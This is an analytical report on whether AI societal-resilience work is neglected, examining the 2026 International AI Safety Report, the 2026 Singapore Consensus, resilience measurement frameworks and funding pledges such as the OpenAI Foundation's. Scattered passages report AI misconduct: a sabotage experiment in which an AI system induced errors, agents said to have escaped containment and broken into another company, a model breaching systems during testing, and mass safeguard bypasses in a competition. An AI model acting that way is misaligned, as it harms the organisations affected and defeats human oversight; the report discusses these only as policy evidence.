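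Funding counts can omit even public money for AI-specific defence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on cyberdefence describes AI tools that test networks for weaknesses and research on repairing software flaws automatically at scale, including DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The challenge belongs in a count of resilience work, but it won't appear in a list of philanthropic funders because a government agency runs it.

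### Whether general spending protects against AI threats

The usual reply is that general spending on security and health may not protect people against what AI changes. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has made a similar argument in The National Interest. According to a summary in CSET's *CyberAI*, he argues that the breakdown of core defences is a deeper threat from AI-assisted hacking than any new tool. If he is right, a large security budget may fund methods that are losing their value.

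One way this could happen is if AI speeds up attacks. Suppose a hospital installs software updates once a month, and criminals usually need six weeks to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. The hospital is then safe from those attacks. If AI cuts the six weeks to two days, the same routine leaves the hospital exposed for up to four weeks each time. The hospital gets less protection from the same security spending, though its offline backups are as useful as before.

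Counting either all or none of general spending as AI resilience would therefore be wrong. Each measure should count in proportion to how well it still works when attackers have AI. For example, if a country spends $500 million on hospital security, the $200 million for backups and emergency drills might keep its full value, and the other $300 million half its value. The country's relevant spending would then be $350 million.

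These proportions are guesses. Few studies have tested resilience measures against AI-assisted attacks, so nobody can say with much confidence how much to discount an ordinary security budget. The lack of evidence about what works makes it harder to tell whether the field is short of money. A trial that compared how hospitals with different defences coped with a simulated AI-assisted attack would help with both questions.

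Some needs are hard to meet from any general budget. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the expert survey, proposes "differential access", in which AI developers give defenders an advantage in using the most capable cyber tools. Developers could promote access widely, manage it, or refuse it by default, but should try to favour defenders in each case. A hospital cannot buy access to a tool the developer has not released, however much it spends on security.

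## The resilience section of the 2026 International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, has an eight-page section on "Building societal resilience" at the end of its chapter on managing risks. The 2025 edition had no such section. Bengio and colleagues added it even as they narrowed the report's scope, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable AI systems.

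The resilience section of the 2026 International AI Safety Report claims that hardly anyone has tested resilience measures against harms linked to AI, and that known investments in these measures are small. These claims come close to calling resilience neglected, though the section does not say so explicitly. The claim about testing has much better support than the claim about investment.

### Measures before, during and after a shock

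Bengio and colleagues justify the section by arguing that society needs its own protection because technical safeguards may fail once people use a system in the real world. Some harms also arise from how AI systems interact with institutions and with each other, which no single developer controls.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts resilience measures by the four functions in its definition: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. For a biological attack, it lists DNA synthesis screening (resist), contact tracing and quarantine (absorb), stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics (recover), and stronger international rules on biosecurity (adapt). It gives similar lists for cyberattacks and for fake media and manipulation, and a list of general measures such as insurance and outside audits. It also applies the scheme to job losses, where unemployment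 insurance helps workers absorb the shock and retraining helps them recover.

A measure can work well and still achieve little if something it depends on fails. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because disrupted roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital that restores its records within a day gains little if the power is still off. Testing a measure in isolation may therefore overstate how much protection it gives.

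### What evidence supports the main examples

Bengio and colleagues begin the section by naming DNA synthesis screening, incident response protocols, media literacy programmes and human-in-the-loop frameworks as examples of resilience measures. The evidence for these measures varies considerably.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, refuse or investigate any orders that contain them, and check who the customer is. According to Bengio and colleagues, buying synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, and it spares an attacker from having to obtain an infectious sample. They cite a paper on safety in synthetic genomics and a think tank's policy recommendations in support of screening, but they give no figure for how many dangerous orders it stops. The 2025 edition included a more direct test of updated screening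 software, but it tested only the software, and an attacker could still order from a company that doesn't screen.

**Incident response protocols** set out in advance who does what in an emergency, such as who disconnects infected machines and who informs the authorities. If technicians have divided a hospital's network into separate segments, they can isolate the infected part while the rest keeps working. The works cited include an international standard for managing security incidents, a study of ransomware and backups, and a report by the research organisation RAND on preparing for a loss of control over AI.

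Bengio and colleagues describe cybersecurity protocols as relatively mature, meaning that organisations have established procedures. This does not show that the procedures work against faster attacks. For example, a plan that gives managers an hour to decide whether to shut down a network may fail if an AI-assisted intruder can spread through it in ten minutes.

Media literacy lessons teach people to check where a claim or an image came from and what AI can fake. The resilience section's sources on these lessons include a randomised experiment in Pakistan and two studies of lessons tailored to communities of colour, all on misinformation in general. The report's section on manipulation, however, finds limited evidence that better education about AI protects people. It cites research in which people who knew a lot about AI, or used it often, were just as likely to be deceived as others. Labels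 on AI-generated content have not proved effective at reducing manipulation either. The resilience section lists media literacy and disclosure without repeating these results, though it recommends neither outright.

**Human-in-the-loop frameworks** let a person approve an AI system's decisions or take over when it fails. The report cites a 2015 survey of how engineers design resilient networks of systems, which predates today's general-purpose AI. To take over, people need spare capacity as well as authority. Suppose an AI model reads 400 scans a day at a hospital whose radiologists could read only 100 in total. If the model fails, three quarters of the scans go unread, even if the hospital's rules let the radiologists take over.

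Approval has a different weakness, because the AI system may mislead the person checking it. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues describe a sabotage experiment in which 108 participants worked with long documents for half an hour while an AI system tried to cause errors. The participants' error rate rose by 40 percentage points. AI agents, which act themselves instead of only giving advice, also leave people fewer chances to step in.

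### "Uneven and largely untested"

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current resilience efforts are "uneven and largely untested". "Uneven" refers mainly to differences in how developed the measures are. Incident response has existed for decades, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. Measures that suit one society may also not suit another, because languages, incomes and institutions differ.

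The report uses "untested" to mean untested "in an AI context", and it notes that its examples come from risks that did not involve AI. Many of the works it cites for these examples are standards, laws, guidelines or reviews of methods, which explain how to do something but don't measure the result. Some measures do have a long record outside AI, and the sources include, for example, a systematic review of contact tracing and quarantine during the COVID-19 pandemic.

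That record is less useful if AI changes what the measure has to do. Quarantine separates infected people from healthy ones regardless of who designed the virus. Patching may protect less than it used to if AI speeds up attacks. Detection software for AI-generated images has almost no earlier record. Labels are a different case because researchers have tested them against manipulation, with disappointing results. A funder reading the overall verdict might pay for more studies of all these measures, although quarantine probably needs them least.

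The verdict is fairly strong as a claim of evidence neglect, because it comes from people who set out to review the research, and many of the more than 100 experts who helped guide the report had a chance to point out missed trials. But the section gives no count of studies and does not explain how the writers searched for them. Relevant trials might exist in research on emergency medicine or industrial safety under names that AI researchers would not look for.

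The other main evidence gap concerns the risks themselves. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is hard to design targeted measures without knowing which risks are most likely or would do the most harm. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), by contrast, consider resilience well suited to problems that nobody can fully define, because it does not require listing every possible failure or testing every solution beforehand (*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*).

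Each view fits some measures better than others. A company can't screen DNA orders without a list of dangerous sequences, whereas an emergency generator helps in almost any power cut. But a hospital that has money for either a second generator or a year of emergency drills needs some idea of which failures are likely in order to choose between them. Simons and colleagues themselves say that resilience always means resilience to a particular threat, and they had to choose a threat before they could measure anything.

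To close the gaps, Bengio and colleagues recommend repeatedly forecasting risks, testing measures on a small scale, evaluating them and adjusting. They expect incident reports to help. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the European Union's code of practice, which commits them to track and report serious incidents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge how this would affect resilience. Incident reports can show where harm occurs, but not whether a defence prevented it elsewhere.

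### AI tools for defenders

The section's most concrete results come from using AI for defence, particularly to find flaws in software. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, which had earlier found the flaw in SQLite, reportedly enabled defenders to stop attackers from exploiting a flaw. This evidence comes from a real attack, but it rests on Google's own account. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a more controlled test, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some they had not planted.

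Because such tools can also help attackers, Bengio and colleagues treat the offence-defence balance as one of the main difficulties for policymakers. They cite a RAND study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Tools for running public services raise a similar problem, because a system that helps a government spot emergencies in large amounts of data could also help it monitor its citizens.

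### Small compared with what?

Bengio and colleagues report that funders have made several "preliminary" commitments to resilience since January 2025. OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, and Anthropic committed $10 million to research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation pledged by far the largest sum, $25 billion, to "causes including technical solutions to AI resilience".

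The International AI Safety Report then calls these investments small relative to overall AI investment, citing the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024 and the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project plans to spend on infrastructure over four years. The comparison holds for most of the listed investments but not for the largest. The table adds an earlier fund from Microsoft and OpenAI that the section also mentions.

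| Money counted as resilience | Amount | Share of $33.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Societal Resilience Fund (Microsoft and OpenAI) | $2 million | 0.006 per cent |
| Anthropic's commitment | $10 million | 0.03 per cent |
| OpenAI's commitment | $50 million | 0.15 per cent |
| 1 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $250 million | 0.74 per cent |
| 10 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $2.5 billion | 7.4 per cent |
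| The OpenAI Foundation's whole pledge | $25 billion | 74 per cent |

The three smaller commitments come to $62 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the investment figure. Including the whole pledge would bring the total to almost three quarters of that figure. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the pledge counts as resilience, and Bengio and colleagues give no breakdown. They may have assumed that only a small part would go to resilience, which would explain why the summary at the start of their section mentions industry-linked commitments "in the tens of millions of dollars" although the main text lists $25 billion. They do not explain the difference, and someone who read only the summary would miss a pledge about 400 times as large as the other three commitments combined.

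The $33.9 billion is one year's investment, but the section gives no period for the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. If the foundation spent all $25 billion on resilience over ten years, it would spend $2.5 billion a year, or 7.4 per cent of the $33.9 billion. Stargate's $500 billion is a pledge too, equal to $125 billion a year over four years. The smaller commitments also have unclear boundaries. Research on how AI affects wages may help a government prepare for job losses, but it does not protect a hospital from an attack.

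The label "resilience" does not reliably identify resilience work. Simons and colleagues warn that the word could become an empty buzzword. They observe that technology companies have used it to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation, citing the announcement of the Microsoft and OpenAI fund as one example. They also raise the objection that the word can shift responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who live with it.

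Even with an agreed definition, the comparison would be weak evidence that resilience is neglected. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that all AI safety philanthropy in 2025 came to roughly $550 million, which is 1.6 per cent of the same $33.9 billion. By this comparison the whole field is neglected, including the research on AI models that gets most of the attention, so it can't show that resilience is more neglected than prevention.

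The International AI Safety Report's other comparison, with the potential scale of the risks, is more relevant, but nobody can calculate the "funding gap" it describes without an estimate of the expected harm. The list of investments is also incomplete. It omits the AI Cyber Challenge and TRACTOR (a DARPA project to convert old computer code into a safer programming language), two US government programmes that support defence. The report describes both a few paragraphs earlier, but it gives no amounts for either.

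### Why markets may pay too little

The section contains a better reason to expect underfunding, which does not depend on the size of the AI industry. The benefits of resilience spread across many people and organisations, so each has little incentive to pay for it. Suppose a network that warns hospitals of new attacks costs $10 million a year and saves each of 100 hospitals $400,000. Together the hospitals would save $40 million, four times the cost, but no single hospital would pay $10 million to save $400,000. The network will therefore not exist unless the hospitals share the cost or a government pays.

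AI developers have weak incentives for a similar reason, since they bear only part of the cost when their systems contribute to harm. Bengio and colleagues describe ways to change this without endorsing any of them. Liability rules and insurance can make the companies responsible for a risk bear more of its cost. Tax credits and government purchasing can reward those who build defences. Governments can also make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product if somebody develops it, as donors did for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. They could also persuade AI companies to offer defenders early or cheaper access to their models.

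This argument implies that private companies will provide too little resilience. It does not show that society as a whole spends too little, because governments already pay for much of it. The argument also applies more to shared protections, such as the warning network, than to a bank's own backups, which mostly benefit the bank.

### Measuring a country's resilience

A funder could avoid some of these problems by measuring resilience directly and paying for whatever is missing. Bengio and colleagues reproduce one attempt to measure resilience, a World Economic Forum survey of how well prepared people thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had 409 respondents from 57 countries, about seven per country on average, and it measured their impressions rather than the countries' defences.

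The report also cites the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues adapted from methods for assessing resilience to disasters. Those methods are useful when a threat is too new for there to be much data on past shocks. The framework groups measurable indicators under three headings:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
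- Coping capacity covers the resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as training security specialists or requiring companies to screen DNA orders.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for instance, is a background condition that also limits the response to an attack. They considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond at all, but decided this would be too hard to measure.

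Gandhi and colleagues trialled the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted the country's banks, airlines, police and telecommunications, causing losses of more than A$1 billion. They suggest that the dependence on foreign technology shown by this outage may be a rough guide to Australia's exposure to AI-related failures.

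The indicators often pointed in different directions:

| Subject | Encouraging indicator | Worrying indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Health system | Fifth in the world for healthcare capacity on the Global Health Security Index | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Cybersecurity in government | Top tier of a United Nations agency's cybersecurity index | Only 15 per cent of government bodies met required practices in 2024 |
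| Cybersecurity in business | 70 per cent of businesses reported taking preventive measures | 30.5 per cent of businesses with ten or more staff suffered attacks, against an OECD average of 19.5 per cent |
| Safety of biological research | Second in the world on the relevant part of the Global Health Security Index | No legal requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale |

Because the trial had no baseline for adequate resilience, a high rank did not show that a country was well protected. In the last row, for example, Australia came second in the world with a score of only 50 per cent. Many of the available figures were rankings, and Gandhi and colleagues did not try to combine the indicators into an overall score.

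Applying the framework to more countries would provide comparisons, but it would not by itself show how much protection is enough. Setting a target for the share of government bodies that follow good security practice would require knowing how much harm each improvement prevents, and that depends on the effectiveness studies that Bengio and colleagues found lacking. Weighting the indicators also requires these studies, since nobody can say how many hospital beds are worth as much as a national warning system.

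Some of the data was also old or only loosely related to what it was supposed to measure. The Global Health Security Index dated from 2021. To estimate the supply of cybersecurity professionals, Gandhi and colleagues used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, though most of these developers probably do not work in security. Gandhi and colleagues cautiously concluded that Australia might benefit from larger medical stockpiles, DNA screening, more training in responding to chemical and biological attacks, and better security practice and staffing in government. These gaps are signs of implementation neglect, because the methods are known but the country has not fully adopted them.

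Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could use such assessments before releasing a model. If a country has weak cyber defences, a company might set its model to refuse more requests there. This could reduce attacks, but it would also restrict technicians in the places that most need help finding flaws. Attackers could avoid it by using a service in another country, so it might hurt defenders more than attackers.

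### Measuring what companies contribute

Gandhi and colleagues treated a country's resilience as something companies should consider when they release AI. In August 2026, Simons and colleagues instead asked how companies' decisions affect society's resilience. They focused on companies that offer AI agents to others, whether or not those companies train the underlying models. In their view, most work on AI governance overlooks these companies because it focuses on the leading model developers.

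The adapted framework keeps the original's three headings, vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and has 16 new indicators. A company adds to society's vulnerability by spreading agents through critical services or giving them wide freedom to act. It adds to coping capacity with tools that stop an agent, record what it did or reverse its mistakes. Adaptive capacity includes testing before release, reporting incidents publicly and giving others better defensive tools. Most of the indicators came from a list of priority practices by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. That list is mainly about how organisations manage risk, so half the indicators fall under adaptive capacity and only four under coping capacity.

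Simons and colleagues tried out the method by searching 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, and kept 142 passages that matched an indicator. Coverage was strong for giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing capabilities and selling defensive security products. It was weaker for emergency shutdown, public incident reports, fixed limits on what Microsoft would release and compensation for people whom an agent harms. Simons and colleagues conclude that coverage was best where resilience fit the company's product strategy and weakest where commitments would conflict with its commercial interests. This is consistent with the International AI Safety Report's argument about incentives, although the sample is only one company.

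The trial also showed that counting passages can mislead. Risk thresholds had the most matches of any indicator, 25, yet the documents promised only further review and safeguards for a model that reached the highest risk level, and did not rule out releasing it. Error correction had 15 matches, but most used "remediation" to mean fixing a security problem, not making up for harm to people. A reader had to interpret the passages to see this, and Simons and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent readers would interpret them the same way.

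Public documents show what a company discloses, which may differ from what it does. A company with good shutdown procedures could keep them private, and another could publish a procedure that its staff ignore. Simons and colleagues accept this limit and propose comparing companies' profiles with incident records to see whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe failures. Such a study would also have to account for how widely each company's agents are used, because a company with ten times as many agents may report more incidents even if each agent is safer.

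## Resilience as the fourth pillar of the 2026 Singapore Consensus

Five months after the International AI Safety Report gave resilience its own section, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made it one of four main areas, alongside risk assessment, development and control. The paper says growing incidents of misuse and malfunction show that preventing harm is not enough alone. This is a good argument that resilience is important, but it does not show that resilience is underfunded, and the paper does not say that it is.

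### The meeting in May

The contributors met in May 2026 on the Singapore island of Sentosa. IMDA, the government agency behind the event, wrote in *International Scientific Exchange 2026* that models had become more capable since the previous year and that misuse was growing, including AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks. It also said companies were about to deploy many more AI agents. The agency wanted faster investment in safety research as a whole and did not single out resilience.

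Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, used "resilience" broadly. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she advised countries like hers to "build resilience, not fear". Her examples included a programme that encourages companies to test their AI systems, a new scheme to accredit independent testers, and guidance on generative AI and scams. Testing a diagnostic model before a hospital buys it may prevent a failure, but it does not help the hospital keep running after one. Teo also called for digital literacy so that people can recognise scams and suspicious content, which is closer to what the Consensus covers in its resilience chapter.

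### The incidents behind the argument

The contributors supported their case with several kinds of evidence:

- **Cyberattacks.** Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model for largely automated attacks in 2025. New models then raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.
- **Sexual abuse material.** Photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse increased by an estimated 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.
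- **Psychological harm.** Chatbots played a part in some suicides, and sometimes encouraged vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans.
- **Biology.** AI models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.
- **Weak safeguards.** In one large competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

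Some of these findings describe harm that has already happened, while others describe tests or expectations. The abuse material is the clearest case of harm. The 26,000 per cent figure comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. It means roughly 260 times as many videos, and increases of that size usually start from a small number; for example, a rise from ten videos to 2,600 would be enough.

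The 1,000 per cent increase is in flaws found, not attacks. This is partly good news if defenders find the flaws first, but it also creates a lot of work. If all of a hospital's software were affected this way, its technicians would go from installing ten urgent patches a month to about 110.

The biological findings come from tests, and the contributors warn that test results often fail to carry over to real settings. They also forecast that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years".

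The document cites Anthropic's report both as evidence of growing misuse and as an example of good detection and response. The case relies on Anthropic's own account that it noticed the activity and blocked it. Cutting off a malicious user is normally a form of prevention, so the case is as much an example of late prevention as of failed prevention.

The competition tests safeguards most directly. It shows that determined people can get past them, but not how many criminals could do the same or how much damage they would cause.

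### Monitoring, incident response and AI agents

The longest of the chapter's three sections covers monitoring the AI "ecosystem", which means tracking AI models, their users, the content they produce and the computing power behind them. Such tracking can give early warning. In one study the contributors cite, researchers analysed posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum and found that talk of emotional dependence had risen sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem.

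One open research problem is how to identify dangerous users without flagging too many harmless ones. Suppose a company has a million users, 100 of whom are criminals, and its software flags 90 per cent of the criminals and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 90 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people. Reducing the error rate for innocent users to 0.01 per cent would cut the 10,000 to about 100. Criminals make the task harder by spreading their work over several accounts, and researchers who test a model's safeguards can look much like criminals.

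The section on incident response and resilience comes closest to what the International AI Safety Report means by resilience. It has five broad goals: preparing for particular threats, using AI for defence, reporting and responding to incidents, teaching the public about AI, and helping institutions recover. Only ten words cover recovery, which would include a hospital's backups. A separate note for policymakers refers readers to this section for faster patching of critical infrastructure and worldwide screening of DNA orders, but the section mentions neither by name.

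The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives shared incident reporting more attention and repeats the 2025 comparison with aviation. Researchers still have to work out which events to report and how companies and countries can exchange the details securely. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participating countries would agree on common categories of incident, exchange information and learn what works before considering a wider system.

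Wong also wanted to learn from near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting rules. For example, an AI model might recommend the wrong dose of a drug, and a nurse might notice in time. One hospital would probably treat this as minor, but if ten hospitals reported the same mistake, they would know the model had a fault.

The remaining section deals with infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Teo agreed in February, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, that the update would cover systems of several interacting agents. Agents now act together on websites such as Moltbook, a social media site built by AI, and the contributors say that people know little about what the agents do there.

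Organisations need a way to tell whose agent they are dealing with. If an agent asks a hospital for a patient's records, for example, the hospital needs to know who sent the agent, whether the patient agreed, and whom to hold responsible if the agent misuses the records. Developers increasingly give agents digital identity credentials, but some popular agents ignore existing conventions, such as the "robots.txt" files in which website owners state which pages automated programs may visit. Tools for detecting and correcting harmful behaviour are less developed and mostly work inside a single system. The contributors also suggest reputation systems, mediation and contracts for agents, but doubt that existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

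### What moved from the 2025 edition

Much of this material appeared in the 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its control chapter included a section on ecosystem monitoring and the paragraph on resilience, and the new chapter incorporates both.

| Topic | Place in the 2025 control chapter | Place in the 2026 resilience chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI use, content, models and computing hardware | Ecosystem monitoring | Ecosystem monitoring |
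| Confirming the identity of AI agents | Ecosystem monitoring | Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents |
| Shared incident reporting | Ecosystem monitoring | Incident response and resilience |
| Protecting infrastructure and coordinating recovery | Societal resilience research | Incident response and resilience |
| AI companies' internal use of their own models | Not in either section | Ecosystem monitoring |
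| Public knowledge of AI | Not in either section | Incident response and resilience |
| Markets, reputation and contracts for AI agents | Not in either section | Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents |

The number of pages per chapter, including title pages, shows the effect of the move:

| Chapter | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 10 |
| Development | 11 | 14 |
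| Control | 7 | 4 |
| Societal resilience | Part of control | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 34 |

The contributors divided the material on control and resilience differently in 2026, but its share of the document stayed at 29 per cent (7 of 24 pages in 2025 and 10 of 34 in 2026). Resilience has its own chapter in the 2026 document, but the chapter takes up about 18 per cent of the pages, and a good part of it is about monitoring. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* nonetheless describes the document as focusing "heavily" on societal resilience, AI agents and openly available models.

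Word counts give a similar result. Excluding citations, the 2026 chapter has roughly 2,000 words, about 17 times as many as the 2025 paragraph on resilience. But it is only about 2.3 times as long as that paragraph and the 2025 section on ecosystem monitoring (about 745 words) combined.

The chapter repeats about 300 to 400 words from the two older sections almost unchanged, mainly on identifying the origin of AI content and models. The other 1,600 or so words, four fifths of the chapter, have no close match in those sections. The amount of new text could be smaller, since some of this may come from other parts of the 2025 edition.

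Not all of the new text is about resilience. One of the largest additions, about 340 words with its summary, covers what AI companies do with their own models before release. Outside authorities may well need this information, but it would not help a hospital recover its records. The section on incident response and resilience has only about 400 words. That is more than three times the length of the 2025 paragraph, but the growth is much smaller than the new chapter heading suggests.

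### Incidents as evidence of neglect

One possible response to failed prevention is to improve it, and governments took this view after a series of incidents became public in July 2026, the month the Singapore document came out. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had breached three companies' systems during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access.

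In September, Wong and 21 other leaders called for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported. Both measures are preventive, but the leaders also asked for shared reporting of serious incidents, which overlaps with the resilience chapter. For a failure like the configuration error, prevention may well take less effort, since one company can check its settings more easily than every possible victim can strengthen its defences.

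A rise in incidents does not necessarily mean that prevention is getting worse. According to the document's executive summary, revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400 per cent in a year, to more than five times its previous level. If use grew fivefold and incidents tripled, the number of incidents per use would fall by 40 per cent. Safeguards would be improving, but society would still have to cope with more total harm, so resilience would matter more. The executive summary gives no overall count of incidents to compare with the growth in use.

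In the 80,000 Hours formula, incidents can raise the estimate of *I*, the good done by solving the whole problem, but they provide no information about *R*, the resources the problem already receives. The contributors did not count grants, staff or papers on resilience, or claim in the chapter that there were too few.

In its risk assessment chapter, the 2026 Singapore Consensus does describe a related subject, research on measuring and forecasting AI's effects on society, as "greatly under-emphasized", and attributes this to the difficulty of the work. It also says that the whole process was meant to identify areas that need more investment, but this applies to all four chapters. Having its own chapter doesn't mean that resilience ranks above other topics. The contributors broadly agreed on the list of priorities, but not all of them agreed on how to rank the items.

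The document has a better argument for resilience than one based on counting incidents. On common benchmarks, models that anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers. If a company's model becomes dangerously good at hacking in January, a downloadable model may match it between April and the following January. Its users could remove the safeguards, and no company could close their accounts. Hospitals would therefore have a year at most to prepare for attacks that use it.

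Bernardi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the falling cost of training. Developers can still prevent some harm from downloadable models, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, which the contributors consider the hardest safeguard to undo later. The delay of 3 to 12 months is more useful to a funder than a rising number of incidents because it gives a rough deadline for particular defences, though the funder would still have to find out who was already working on them.

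### Research or adoption

The contributors do point to implementation neglect. They report "large implementation gaps" in ecosystem monitoring and further gaps in incident response.

Content provenance methods show where a picture or text came from. The earlier edition of the Singapore Consensus asked for both better methods and their integration into products, but the 2026 edition called standardisation and integration the largest barrier.

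An example shows why adoption can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a photograph carries a digital label recording its origin and passes through a camera, an editing program and a social media site. If each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the label, about half the photographs arrive with it. If software reads those labels correctly 90 per cent of the time, viewers learn the origin of 46 per cent of all photographs. Research that made this software 99 per cent accurate would raise the figure to 51 per cent. Getting the companies behind the camera, editing program and site to keep 95 per cent of labels each would instead raise it to 77 per cent.

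Research grants would do little to achieve the larger gain in this example. But adoption can be expensive too, because someone has to negotiate the standard and pay engineers to change the products. An "implementation gap" may therefore involve a shortage of money for adoption rather than for research. At the May meeting, Teo welcomed offers to fund the research projects that the contributors had prioritised, but she named no funders or sums.

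Some of the problems do require research. The contributors consider the science of child safety fairly mature and name standardisation and adoption among the main constraints, but they also see a need for safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Those safeguards, like good tools for correcting harmful behaviour by AI agents across several organisations, must be developed before companies can adopt them.

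In their conclusion, the contributors say that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in managing AI risks, because market incentives alone did not lead companies to prevent some incidents that researchers had long predicted. If so, these incidents are better evidence for stronger rules on AI developers than for more resilience research.

### Could resilience weaken prevention?

If society gets better at absorbing harm, AI companies may feel less pressure to prevent it. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks on hospitals. Safeguards in AI models stop 90, and the other 10 cost the hospitals $1 million each, or $10 million in total. The hospitals then buy better backups, which halve the cost of each attack and reduce their losses to $5 million. If the AI companies then relax their safeguards so that only 80 attacks fail, losses return to $10 million. The hospitals have paid for the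 backups and are no safer, while the companies have saved money on safeguards.

The contributors reply that resilience complements prevention. They kept the other three chapters and called for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt good safety practices. In the example, a rule requiring AI companies to keep stopping 90 per cent of attacks would preserve the benefit of the backups. This is a reasonable answer as long as governments enforce such rules. However, the document leaves the design of those rules to others and gives no advice on how to divide a limited budget between resilience and prevention.

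Resilience is harder to achieve against the most severe risks. The contributors define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", which rules out recovery almost by definition. The loss-of-control case of Bernardi and colleagues had already shown this difficulty. Society could still try to limit the damage, or to resist beforehand, for instance by securing the computers that such a system might take over.

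The contributors recognise part of this problem, noting that building resilience benefits from repeated practice but offers few opportunities for it. They recommend learning from today's smaller incidents before larger ones arrive. Their example is the wave of cyber threats they expected after Anthropic released information about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. Defenders could use lessons from that wave to prepare for the next generation of models. This approach suits cyberattacks, which hit hospitals around the world often enough to compare what worked, but it is less suited to an engineered pandemic or a loss of control, where the first serious case could also be the worst.

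## Where funding went in 2025 and 2026, and whether the documents moved it

Funders promised far more for AI resilience in 2025 and 2026 than they had before, and the largest known commitments came from OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. In October 2025 the foundation made the biggest, a pledge of $25 billion for health and AI resilience. The two documents that gave resilience a prominent place came out in February and July 2026, so they cannot have prompted the pledge. The foundation could afford it because OpenAI's restructuring gave it a fortune in shares.

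### From $2 million to $25 billion

In early May 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund to support AI education for voters and vulnerable communities (Benton Institute, *Microsoft and OpenAI launch Societal Resilience Fund*). The recipients included a coalition that develops ways to record where digital content came from, and a technology programme for older Americans. That August, the programme's staff were preparing in-person and online training, partly to help older people protect themselves against misuse of AI (Aging in Place Technology Watch, 2024).

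This work fits the definition of societal resilience because a pensioner who knows how convincing a cloned voice can be has a better chance of resisting a scam. But the fund was tiny, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* later found limited evidence that education about AI protects people from deception.

OpenAI's non-profit parent had little money of its own at that time. It paid out about $7.6 million in 2024 (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026).

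In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which can make profits but has a stated social purpose. The non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26 per cent. At the end of 2025, it held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

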